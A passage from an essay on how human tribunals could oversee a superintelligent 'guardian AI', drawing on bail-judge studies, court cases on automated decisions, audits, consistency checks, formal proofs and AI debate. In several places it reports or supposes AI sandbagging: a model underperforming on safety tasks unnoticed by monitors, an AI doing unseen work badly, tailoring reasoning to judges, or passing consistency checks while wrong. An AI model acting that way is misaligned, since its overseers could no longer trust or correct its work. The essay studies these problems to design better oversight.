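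On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the tool's would have, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to release. These judges resemble the imagined tribunal that strikes down orders at random. A real tribunal could not use the same method to check its own work, because some judges would have to let nearly all the dangerous research go ahead.

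Results elsewhere are less damning. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on judges and risk scores, including the first randomised trial in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendation followed it 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who had not seen it. In that court the tool seems to have been less accurate than the judges, recommending cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended, so overruling it may have been sensible.

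None of these tools is very accurate. Given one defendant who later got into trouble and one who did not, typical pretrial tools rate the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The evidence from bail courts therefore comes from a small gap in capability between judges and tools. If most judges do no better than chance when they overrule a mediocre tool, they would be unlikely to do better when overruling a superintelligence's predictions.

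Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on these tools, and one study they cite found that the tools' influence faded over time. Almost the opposite happened with the radiologists, perhaps because they had just watched their tool succeed ten times in a row, while bail judges often see theirs fail. If that is the reason, a tribunal reviewing a very accurate guardian AI would be more likely to approve everything than to overrule at random.

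Judges who overrule the system at random need the opposite remedy from judges who approve everything. Limiting the power to overrule reduces random interventions but does nothing about automatic approval. Making judges commit to a view before they see the machine's might reduce automation bias. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists who diagnosed first and saw AI advice afterwards corrected between 35% and 47% of their errors, although they sometimes replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one. But a judge who has already committed to a view may also be quicker to overrule.

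### The judges who beat the tool

The remaining 10% of bail judges made better decisions than the tool when they overruled it. They were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overruled the tool about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with much the same profile on the factors it used.

The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they handled information that the tool did not have. The report on each defendant included details outside the score, such as warnings from a pretrial officer that the person was a threat to someone. The better judges gave these warnings proper weight. In a survey, they said they cared about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges put more weight on race and other demographic facts, and their decisions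 gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also began detaining more low-risk people after an irrelevant event, the arrest of a different defendant for a serious violent crime while on release.

So the useful reviewers knew something the system did not, and could tell that it mattered. The tribunal might sometimes be in that position. Suppose the laboratory's director testifies that the riskiest experiment ended last month, and the guardian AI's data are six weeks old. Any judge can see that this is relevant. But the judges would lose their advantage once someone told the AI, which could work out the effect on its estimate better than they could. When new facts like this emerge, it would usually be wiser to send the order back than to strike it down.

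The bail study suggests that it would be hard to write a treaty that ensures only the better judges are appointed. Even with about 600 cases per judge and a clear measure of success, Angelova and colleagues could rarely say with confidence which judges beat the tool, though they could estimate what share did. The tribunal would hear far fewer cases, many of them without a known right answer.

### Laws that require a human

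Many legal systems respond to flawed machines by requiring human involvement. In *State v. Loomis*, a judge who had seen the defendant's high COMPAS risk score sentenced him to six years in prison. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but said that the score could not be decisive and that judges must give independent reasons for their sentences. It also required written warnings with each score, for example that the score describes groups of offenders and not the individual. A judge swayed by the score can still meet these conditions by finding other reasons for the same sentence. A general warning that the tool makes mistakes also doesn't help judges identify which scores are wrong.

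Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further by regulating the design of "high-risk" systems, including some that assist courts. Their makers must build them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. The article doesn't address whether the people who overrule a system are right more often than the system. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it for uses such as courts until as late as December 2027.

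Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, has given people rights when a significant decision about them is based solely on automated processing of personal data. They can get information about the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that these rights do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. An official who merely signs the machine's answer should not count as meaningfully involved. One who overrules it at random might well count, although random overruling makes decisions worse and people would then lose their right to contest them under Article 22C.

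Huq argues that an older duty to make reasonable inquiries can fill part of the gap. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, an education secretary had ordered a council to abandon its grammar schools because he doubted it could select pupils in time. Lord Diplock found that the minister had not taken reasonable steps to learn whether it could. Huq would require officials who rely on AI to inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. Courts enforce this duty lightly, intervening only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, doubts that this is enough. Huq thinks it can be, because failing to ask how well a system works becomes less rational the more an official relies on it.

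This duty would suit a guardian AI whose orders needed a human official's signature. The tribunal could ask, without knowing any virology, whether the official had examined the system's record on similar orders. But the official might have to admit that there is no such record for pandemics that never happened.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, makes the broadest criticism of such laws. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight most of them require. He argued that the policies also do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, and the employee overseeing the system gets the blame when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate for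 the task and that the proposed oversight works, and he would let the public reject the plan.

One reply is that Green's critics and supporters are often comparing AI-assisted people with different alternatives. People who use an AI more accurate than they are do worse than the AI alone, but better than people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the second comparison is the important one where law or ethics rules out full automation, or where the AI's values differ from ours. If a state would never let a machine sentence anyone by itself, giving judges a useful AI tool doesn't make sentencing worse than it would otherwise be.

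Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the evidence should calm fears that judges treat algorithms as a shortcut. But judges who reject an algorithm's advice without improving on it are not providing effective oversight either.

Defenders can also say that a human decision-maker is there to hear people and answer for the result, regardless of the effect on accuracy. That is a fair reason to have the tribunal, but it doesn't show that the tribunal will catch bad predictions, which is the claim Green mainly disputes. If states agreed to a guardian AI because they believed judges would check its risk estimates, and the judges could not, the tribunal would have helped create the power it was supposed to limit.

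### From bail hearings to a tribunal

Courts that review public bodies work very differently from the people in these studies. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender said very little. No one had a strong reason to show the judge where the tool had gone wrong. The tribunal would hear from a laboratory that has its own experts and a great deal to lose, so it should find more of the errors that someone can point out.

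Hearing arguments could also make the judges easier to mislead. Doctors who had the correct answer gave it up about two times in three after seeing a plausible source, and a hearing would show the judges many plausible sources. The laboratory's lawyers could challenge the weak sources only to the extent that they understood them.

Having to give reasons might stop some of the worst interventions. A bail judge who had to write down "another defendant committed a violent crime last week" as a reason would probably reconsider. But judges in the war-crimes experiment had to give reasons and still treated the unlikeable defendant more harshly.

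The type of question probably matters more than the setting. People improved results when they were better at the task than the system, and judges would probably be better at deciding whether the laboratory had a fair chance to respond. The new analysis of generative AI also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though it did not establish that dividing the work was the cause. A tribunal that decided questions of fairness afresh and left the risk estimate alone would fit this evidence much better than one with a general power to overrule.

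Courts also have several judges decide together, an advantage that few of these experiments tested. In the earlier example, a single judge who was right 80% of the time had only a 3.9% chance of being right when disagreeing with the system. If three such judges make their mistakes independently and all disagree with the system, the chance that the order is wrong rises to 39%. With five judges, it is 91%, but they would unanimously object to only a third of the wrong orders. Real judges have similar training and listen to the same lawyers, so their mistakes would overlap, and unanimous disagreement would be weaker evidence of a wrong order than these figures suggest. On the 2-in-100 estimate, all five might disagree with the AI for the same bad reason.

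## Can a court check how a decision was made when it cannot check the decision?

A tribunal that cannot assess the 2-in-100 estimate can still ask how the guardian AI arrived at it. Bazelon recommended this approach, called process review, for judges who could not follow the science. Courts have already used it against several automated systems.

### Three systems that lost in court

In 2016 a state agency in Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses to decide how much home care disabled people should get. *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026), an article by Arvind Salem in The Regulatory Review, describes how the algorithm cut an amputee's care because the patient had no "foot problems". Nearly half of recipients ended up worse off. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court left in place an order blocking the algorithm because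 the agency had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the new method, not because the algorithm was inaccurate. A trial judge struck down the agency's rule on the same ground the next year.

Houston's school district scored teachers with a commercial program that compared pupils' test results with the results it had predicted for them. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. The company kept the program's code secret, and the teachers' own expert could not reproduce the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected the argument that the scores were too unreliable for any rational district to use, but let the teachers go to trial on the claim that they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were calculated correctly. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores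 that nobody could verify.

South Africa's case concerns the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant, which pays R370 (about $23) a month to people with no other income. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and officials often treated automated checks of bank accounts and government databases as final. *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people, but the number receiving the grant fell from 16 million to 5.6 million. In January 2025 the High Court declared the regulations that authorised the checks unconstitutional. It agreed with campaigners that the system irrationally and unfairly denied the grant to people with a legal right to it. *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the judge also saw an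 "ulterior purpose" to exclude people in the system's design. The ruling may not stand, as the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*).

The campaigners told the appeal judges that the databases had a 33% error rate and that 99% of applicants' own appeals had failed. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) calls the second figure a rejection rate. If a third of the people who appealed had been wrongly refused, the officials hearing their appeals missed at least 32 of every 33 mistakes, and a court can work that out without examining anyone's bank account.

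None of these judges had to be better than the system at assigning care, rating teachers or estimating incomes. But the systems were much cruder than the judges, and anyone who heard about the amputee could tell that something had gone wrong. The rulings therefore show little about reviewing a system that usually decides better than its reviewers. The Houston case is the most relevant, because the judge found a possible defect without deciding whether the scores were any good. Disclosing the code might have solved the problem in that case, but it would not solve it for a superintelligence's estimate.

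### Careful design, bad results

Hard look review, the test from *State Farm*, goes further than these rulings because it requires a court to check whether the decision-maker considered what mattered. *Machine Rulemaking*, an unsigned 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains why that check is difficult when an agency relies on machine learning.

In one of the paper's examples, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) trains a model on reports of side effects. The model predicts that drugs with a certain chemical structure and certain ingredients are very likely to harm children if taken by mouth. Nobody at the FDA can see why, and past data do not confirm it. But the model has a good record of predicting side effects, so the FDA orders extra testing for all such drugs.

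Some scholars think the FDA could easily defend this rule by showing that it designed the model sensibly, trained it on relevant data and tested its accuracy. They add that courts have never needed to "peer into the minds of government administrators" either. The note accepts that this evidence would probably satisfy a court, but objects that a carefully designed model can still produce arbitrary results. Amazon, for example, spent four years on a program to pick out the best job applicants. Because most of the CVs it learned from were men's, the program marked down any that contained the word "women's". The engineers corrected the bias they found, but eventually gave up because they could not guarantee that the program would not discriminate in some other way.

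The same gap weakens the test of relevant factors. Suppose the law requires the FDA to consider three factors. The FDA can feed the model data on all three, but the model might put 99.99% of the weight on two, or infer a forbidden fourth factor from the data and use it. The FDA would have formally met the requirement without knowing which factors it had relied on.

Judges would also struggle to review the design. In a 2011 case about Alaska's beluga whales, the court could follow an agency's population model because each variable stood for something real, such as deaths from killer whales. With machine learning, the two sides might argue over which algorithm the engineers should have used to adjust the model during training, a question that a judge could not answer with common sense.

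According to the note, courts should not respond by deferring on everything. On its reading, judges deferred in *Baltimore Gas* because the question was hard, not because the agency's tools were complicated. A very sophisticated model may extract the date of someone's last medical appointment, but any clerk can check that date. Likewise, the tribunal should not defer on what is in the laboratory's freezers just because a superintelligence counted the contents.

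The note proposes moving more of the review to after a rule takes effect. Agencies would publish yearly reports on each model's error rates and strange results, and people could challenge the model's continued use. Absurd results are easier to notice than to predict. Nobody would think to test in advance for a model that delays disability claims only from people named Daniel, but a yearly report would reveal it. Such review would suit a guardian AI that issued thousands of orders, because a pattern might look wrong even if each order seemed defensible.

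### Reasons written afterwards

*Machine Rulemaking* assumes that a model cannot describe its own reasoning. Current models do describe their reasoning, and fluently, but Salem points out in The Regulatory Review that the reason a model gives may not be the reason it used. American lawyers call it "pretext" when an official reaches a decision for a forbidden reason and then writes down a permitted one. Courts know this sometimes happens, and they mostly respond by policing procedure. Salem thinks they should be less tolerant with AI, because government can do without imperfect models but has to rely on imperfect officials. Officials also swear oaths, can blow the whistle on colleagues and work under freedom-of-information laws, all of which encourage honesty.

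Courts sometimes catch pretext by comparing the stated reason with earlier records. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the record showed that the secretary had wanted the question long before adopting that explanation. The tribunal reviewing the guardian AI could similarly demand the AI's intermediate reasoning and check whether it matches the stated reason.

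A small experiment shows what checking how a decision was made can catch. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) asked language models whether claims in British employment cases had been filed on time. In two of seven answers from OpenAI's gpt-5.4, the model's working showed that the claim was late, but its verdict was that the claim was on time. Across three GPT models this happened in 6 of 21 answers, and the reverse never happened. The answer format put the verdict before the working, so the models may have produced the verdict without first doing the calculation, but the researchers could not tell whether they had.

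A judge could find that mistake because the working was a sum involving dates. The working behind the 2-in-100 estimate might be unreadable. Even if it was readable, a system that predicted judges would read it might have tailored it to them.

Caputo hopes that researchers will eventually be able to read a system's reasoning from its internal activity, which nobody can do with an official's brain. They might then see whether the system really considered tighter containment before ordering the laboratory to stop. Caputo acknowledges that current techniques give only limited insight into large models.

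### Deferring to an audit

Caputo thinks that, until then, courts should stop asking agencies to explain their AI systems' decisions, because the explanations would mostly be made up afterwards. He proposes "deference to audit", in which a court asks whether competent people have tested the system. American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact, so judges could not study every system themselves.

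The agency first compiles a "Model and System Dossier", which becomes part of the record that a court reviews. The table lists its main entries, with the laboratory's case added.

| Entry | What the agency records | In the laboratory's case |
|---|---|---|
| Role | What the system decides and what people still do | Can any official stop an order before it takes effect? |
| Data | What the system learned from, and the gaps | Are accident records from secretive laboratories missing? |
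| Performance | Error rates, including for different groups | Did past forecasts of leaks come true? |
| Stress tests | Attempts to make the system fail | Could a rival's false reports get a laboratory closed? |
| Monitoring | How the agency will notice falling accuracy | Are leaks becoming rarer than the system expects? |
| Explanations | What the system can show about a decision, and how reliable that is | Can it divide the 2-in-100 estimate into parts? |
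| Changes | Every retraining or update, with reasons | Which version issued the order? |

The agency must update the dossier, give public notice and explain the likely effects whenever it makes a "material model change". Caputo requires this because retraining a model can amend a rule without anyone following the process for amending it. An update might count as material if it changed how many people the system approved, which factors drove its answers, how it treated different groups, or its basic architecture. Engineers could run the old and new versions on the same test cases. If the new guardian AI would close 40 of 1,000 test laboratories and the old one would have closed 20, the states should learn of the difference before the new version issues any orders. A system that learned continuously would have no separate versions to compare, so the treaty would have to set dates for the comparison.

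Several bodies would share the auditing. Units inside each agency would do much of it, but they might have the same blind spots as the people who built the system, so outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would check their work. A central office would examine the systems that affect the most people or the most serious decisions.

A court would presume the technical side of the agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had met the auditing standards, and would review it more sceptically if it had not. Challengers could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias the auditors missed or a known failure that nobody fixed, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general. When a company claimed trade secrecy, the court could show the details to the challenger's experts in confidence. The laboratory might use the dossier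 to prove that the guardian AI's forecasts of leaks had been double what they should have been at buildings with new filters.

Caputo designed this for human agencies that use AI as a tool. A guardian AI would be both the tool and the agency, and if it wrote its own dossier, the tribunal would be deferring to the AI's assessment of itself. The treaty would therefore need a separate inspectorate. Even then, inspectors could check forecasts of leaks against actual leaks, but they could not check the estimated chance of a pandemic after an escape in this way. The tribunal should apply the presumption only to the parts of an estimate that inspectors have tested.

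Caputo's proposal adds procedure to a government that he thinks already has too much of it. He says it will work only if the resources needed for oversight grow more slowly than the complexity of what is overseen. He expects this because checking work usually takes fewer resources than producing it, and because one audit can serve thousands of decisions. If the resources needed rise in step with complexity, he writes, the dossier will be "another sediment layer" of procedure.

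Suppose each new version of a system is twice as complex as the last, and each audit costs 40% more than the one before. After ten new versions, complexity has grown about 1,000-fold but the cost of an audit has grown only 29-fold, so the proposal passes Caputo's test. But audit costs could grow this slowly because auditors keep running the tests they understand, even though those tests no longer cover the system's important abilities. Caputo's test should therefore include whether audits still find faults, which could be measured by planting some in advance and counting how many the auditors catch.

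### Contradictions that a judge can see

A reviewer can detect some mistakes without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use the fact that true answers to related questions must be consistent with each other. For example, a team cannot be more likely to win the World Cup than to survive the group stage. If a model's forecasts imply otherwise, a reviewer can tell that at least one of them is wrong without knowing how good the team is.

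Researchers tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far better than any human. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win. Yet in about 180 of 200,000 such positions, doing so changed Leela's rating by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move, then lowered its estimate of that player's chance of winning from 68% to zero once the move was played. Someone who would lose every game against Leela could still use these inconsistencies to prove that it had misjudged the positions.

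The failures were rare and took effort to find. A targeted search for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. Giving Leela eight times as much search per position reduced the failures, but only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

The researchers also gave the records of 1,560 real defendants to GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, and asked whether each should get bail. They then made some of the records better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it when the defendant had a worse criminal record. A judge might not know who deserved bail in any of these cases, but could see that the model had gone wrong.

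They found many more contradictions in forecasts of future events. The table shows the share of tests with a serious contradiction, along with a similar question for the guardian AI.

| What must hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | A question for the guardian AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | What is the chance that the research causes no pandemic? |
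| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% | Is the estimate the same in the treaty's other languages? |
| Running totals never fall and sporting records never get worse | 42.0% | 16.0% | Is the risk over 20 years at least as high as over ten? |
| Conditional probabilities fit together (Bayes' rule) | 68.6% | 58.8% | Do the chances of an escape, and of a pandemic after one, multiply to 2 in 100? |

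These models are long out of date, but newer ones also contradict themselves. Zhyrko and colleagues asked gpt-5.4 six related questions about each of their seven cases, such as when the deadline fell and how many days late the claim was. When asked each question separately, the model contradicted itself on four of the seven cases. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 small models that give probabilities for fixed sets of answers. The probabilities for a question and its mechanical opposite ("Is it false that…?") added up properly in only 7% of tests on average, and for more natural opposites in 42%. These models are far smaller than the leading systems, so a guardian AI would surely do much better, but the chess results suggest that it might still contradict itself occasionally.

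### Consistent and wrong

Feng's most useful result for a court is that a decision-maker can be highly consistent without knowing anything. A program that ignored the question and gave every possible answer the same probability scored 89.4 out of 100 for consistency, while the 21 real models scored between 56.5 and 83.9. The program was right 39.8% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Removing contradictions does not necessarily remove errors either. When Zhyrko and colleagues put all six questions to gpt-5.4 in a single request, it stopped contradicting itself, but it got four of the seven verdicts right instead of five. Seven cases are too few to show that accuracy fell, but there is no sign that it rose. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test of models on legal contracts, points to one reason: a model that makes the same mistake every time counts as consistent.

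Some evidence points the other way. According to Feng, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate when checked against what happened. Consistency may therefore be a reasonable clue to the accuracy of ordinary models. I expect it would be a much worse clue for a superintelligence that knew judges were looking for contradictions, because making answers agree is easier than making them true.

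A guardian AI might put the chance of a pandemic after an escape at 20% for every laboratory when the true figure is 2%. Its estimates would still rank the laboratories in the right order, add up correctly and match the accident records. It would therefore pass every check in the table, even though its estimate for the laboratory was ten times too high.

Some apparent contradictions are also false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) checked 967 of them by hand and found that 62% on average were real faults. Others arose because a question had more than one right answer. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity". Answers that break the laws of probability can't be explained this way, so a tribunal should trust tests based on those laws more than tests that reword a question. Even a real contradiction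 doesn't show which answer is wrong. If the guardian AI gives a probability of 2 in 100 in its order and 1 in 1,000 when the judges rephrase the question, the order may still be correct. The judges should send it back and ask for an explanation.

Judges should also put related questions to separate copies of the system that share no memory, as police interview witnesses in separate rooms, because gpt-5.4's contradictions disappeared when it saw all the questions together. They need to say what each forecast should assume. Fluri and colleagues warn that their method does not handle predictions that affect what they predict. A guardian AI that expected to win its case and stop the research could truthfully say that the research will almost certainly cause no pandemic, so the judges should ask how likely a pandemic is if the research continues.

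Finding no contradictions proves very little, as Fluri and colleagues say. The judges may have asked the wrong questions, and the better the system, the more questions they would need to ask to find a mistake.

### Work that reviewers do not see

Audits and consistency checks examine only some of what a decision-maker does, and this can change how the decision-maker works. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models an agency that can improve its rules through effort. An overseer sees only part of that effort, and its only power is to block new rules. The agency puts too much effort into work the overseer can see and too little into the rest. Review can make the rules better or worse overall.

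An example, not taken from their model, shows how both can happen. Suppose the quality of an order is the square root of the hours spent on its dossier plus the square root of the hours spent on everything else. With 50 hours on each, quality is 14.1. If review leads the agency to work 40 extra hours on the dossier, quality rises to 16.6. If the agency takes those hours from the unseen work instead, quality falls to 12.6, although the dossier looks just as good.

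In this model, the agency has no reason to hide its work, so reforms that force it to disclose more do little good. Informing the overseer better or reducing the work of disclosure helps more. A guardian AI could probably do both the dossier and the unseen work, so it would be less likely to run short of effort. But if its aims were wrong, it might do the unseen work badly on purpose.

Something like this has already happened. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, against about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. OpenAI said its monitors mostly missed the behaviour, but comparing the matched tasks made it plain. The tribunal's inspectors could set similar pairs of tasks for a guardian AI, but only where they knew enough to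 grade the answers.

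## Can a weaker judge verify a stronger reasoner's work?

Checking an answer can take far less ability than producing it. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. Trying the primes in order, starting from 2, takes 23 attempts to find one that divides evenly. Someone who is given the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication, without knowing where it came from. For a 600-digit number, finding the factors can be hopeless, but a computer can still check them in a fraction of a second.

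The guardian AI's 2-in-100 estimate has no obvious equivalent to a pair of factors, which the tribunal could check by multiplying them, without deferring at all. But researchers have found several ways to make hard claims checkable, and some would work on parts of the laboratory's case.

### Questions that a bluffer cannot prepare for

In what computer scientists call an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier chooses its questions at random to guard against deception.

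Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two pens that look identical to her, and a witness says that one is red and the other green. The judge puts the pens behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped. A witness who can see the colours will always be right, while one who is bluffing has to guess and has less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the judge has excellent evidence that the pens differ, even though she still cannot see the colours.

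This works because the judge knows the answer to her own question and the witness cannot predict the coin. The tribunal could test some of a guardian AI's abilities in the same way. To test whether the system can tell from maintenance records which laboratories will leak, the judges could give it 20 pairs of old, unpublished records and ask which laboratory in each pair later had a leak. A perfect score would show that the ability is real. It wouldn't show that the system used the ability honestly in the case before them, because nobody yet knows whether that laboratory will leak.

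Ordinary questioning gives much less protection. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people questioned a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer, many of their mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

### Seventeen million lines

Mathematics has the best recent example of a weak checker and a strong reasoner. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second without sleeping would take more than six months.

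*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how Lean's users certified the proof the next day. Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, which accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules. This requires no mathematical insight, and it doesn't matter whether a genius or a machine wrote the step.

The kernel might contain a bug, though. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean's developers therefore recommend running several independently written checkers, in the hope that no two share the same bug. This became more urgent in 2026, when AI got very good at finding such bugs and people found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Breitner created a new checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

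Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that, in another set of checks, a second program accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. A version of the proof with only 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and six checkers accepted it after five hours.

Nobody had to understand the proof to verify it, so mathematicians could be sure that the theorem was true while they were still working out why. Rubinstein's attempt at a readable explanation had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Rost worries that people will be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasoning, but that difficulty did not prevent verification here.

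People still had to confirm that the theorem in the code was the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, shows how easily they can get this wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean also allows zero, which makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

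The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because experts had already vetted its statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement. The statements of other theorems are harder to vet. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those 290 did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. Another company announced a checked proof of a theorem that classifies the basic kinds of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

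### An order with a proof attached

A guardian AI could attach a formal proof to each of its orders. The proof might take as premises the system's own estimates of at least a 10% chance of an escape and at least a 20% chance of a pandemic after one. A checker would confirm that these put the risk above the earlier treaty limit of 1 in 200 and that the treaty permits the order. It could also confirm that the system gave the laboratory the required notice, if the judges accepted the dates.

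The checker could print a complete list of the premises, as Lean does for the assumptions behind a theorem, though it could not determine whether they were true. The list for the Riemann hypothesis contained only Lean's three standard axioms. The laboratory's list would contain at least two claims that its scientists reject. The judges would then know exactly what they had to believe to uphold the order, and the system could not hide an extra assumption in hundreds of pages of reasons.

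Someone would first have to translate the treaty into formal language, and the translation could contain mistakes like the zero in Fermat's theorem. Suppose the treaty lets the system close a laboratory only if every milder measure would fail. A formal version might require that every measure on the system's list of alternatives fails. In logic, that condition is met if the list is empty. A guardian AI that had considered no alternatives could then prove that its order was lawful, even though the road safety agency lost *State Farm* because it had ignored an alternative.

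The treaty's drafters could reduce this danger by writing and testing the formal rules before any dispute arose. Nobody could have tailored Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Alpöge's proof, because the statement was already in the library. But someone must still choose a formal definition for a word like "serious", and a proof checker cannot do that.

### Narrowing a dispute to one fact

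Some claims are too hard for a person to check even when the answer comes with evidence. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two equally capable AI systems to expose each other's mistakes:

1. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, which can attack what the other has said.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most useful true information.
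4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and both learn from the result over many debates.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that claim is true, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

A debate can settle a question that the judge could not settle alone, such as how many primes there are below a given number. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. Bob makes her split the total, and she says that four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure, so she splits it into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. He disputes the second figure again, and she says that the two primes are 13 and 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. The judge only had to do some addition and test one number. With a billion numbers instead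 of 16, Alice and Bob would need only about 30 splits to reach a number that the judge could test.

Debates can be short because they follow only the line of argument that the two sides dispute. Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show which questions a debate could help a judge settle. A judge working alone can settle only questions that are easy to compute. If a single system supplies evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as what the factors of 8,051 are. With a long enough debate between perfect players, the same judge could settle any question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, including which player should win a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

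In the original debate scheme, the honest debater might have needed an impossible amount of computation to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest debater can win with a manageable amount, even if the dishonest debater uses vastly more.

Part of the laboratory's case could narrow in the same way. Suppose a second AI, as capable as the guardian AI, argues for the laboratory. Both AIs accept that an escaped virus would have a 20% chance of causing a pandemic, and that infected staff create a 2% chance of an escape.

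| What they dispute | Guardian AI | Laboratory's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the research causes a pandemic | 2% | 0.4% |
| Chance that a virus escapes | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that it escapes through the ventilation | 8% | Almost none |
| Are the new filters in place in the most dangerous room? | No | Yes |

An inspector can open the duct and check for the filters. If they are there, the risk is below the treaty's limit, and the judges can set the order aside without learning any virology.

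If the two systems disagreed instead about the 20% chance of a pandemic after an escape, their debate might never reach anything an inspector could look at. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden, and the inspector may likewise have no way to observe the chance of a pandemic.

### What judges gained from debate

In a first experiment, Irving and colleagues used a simple program as the judge and had it identify handwritten digits from six pixels each. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest system and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. The lying system had to commit to a digit at the start. When it could change its answer, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4%. This supports the American rule that an agency must defend its decision on the grounds it originally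 gave.

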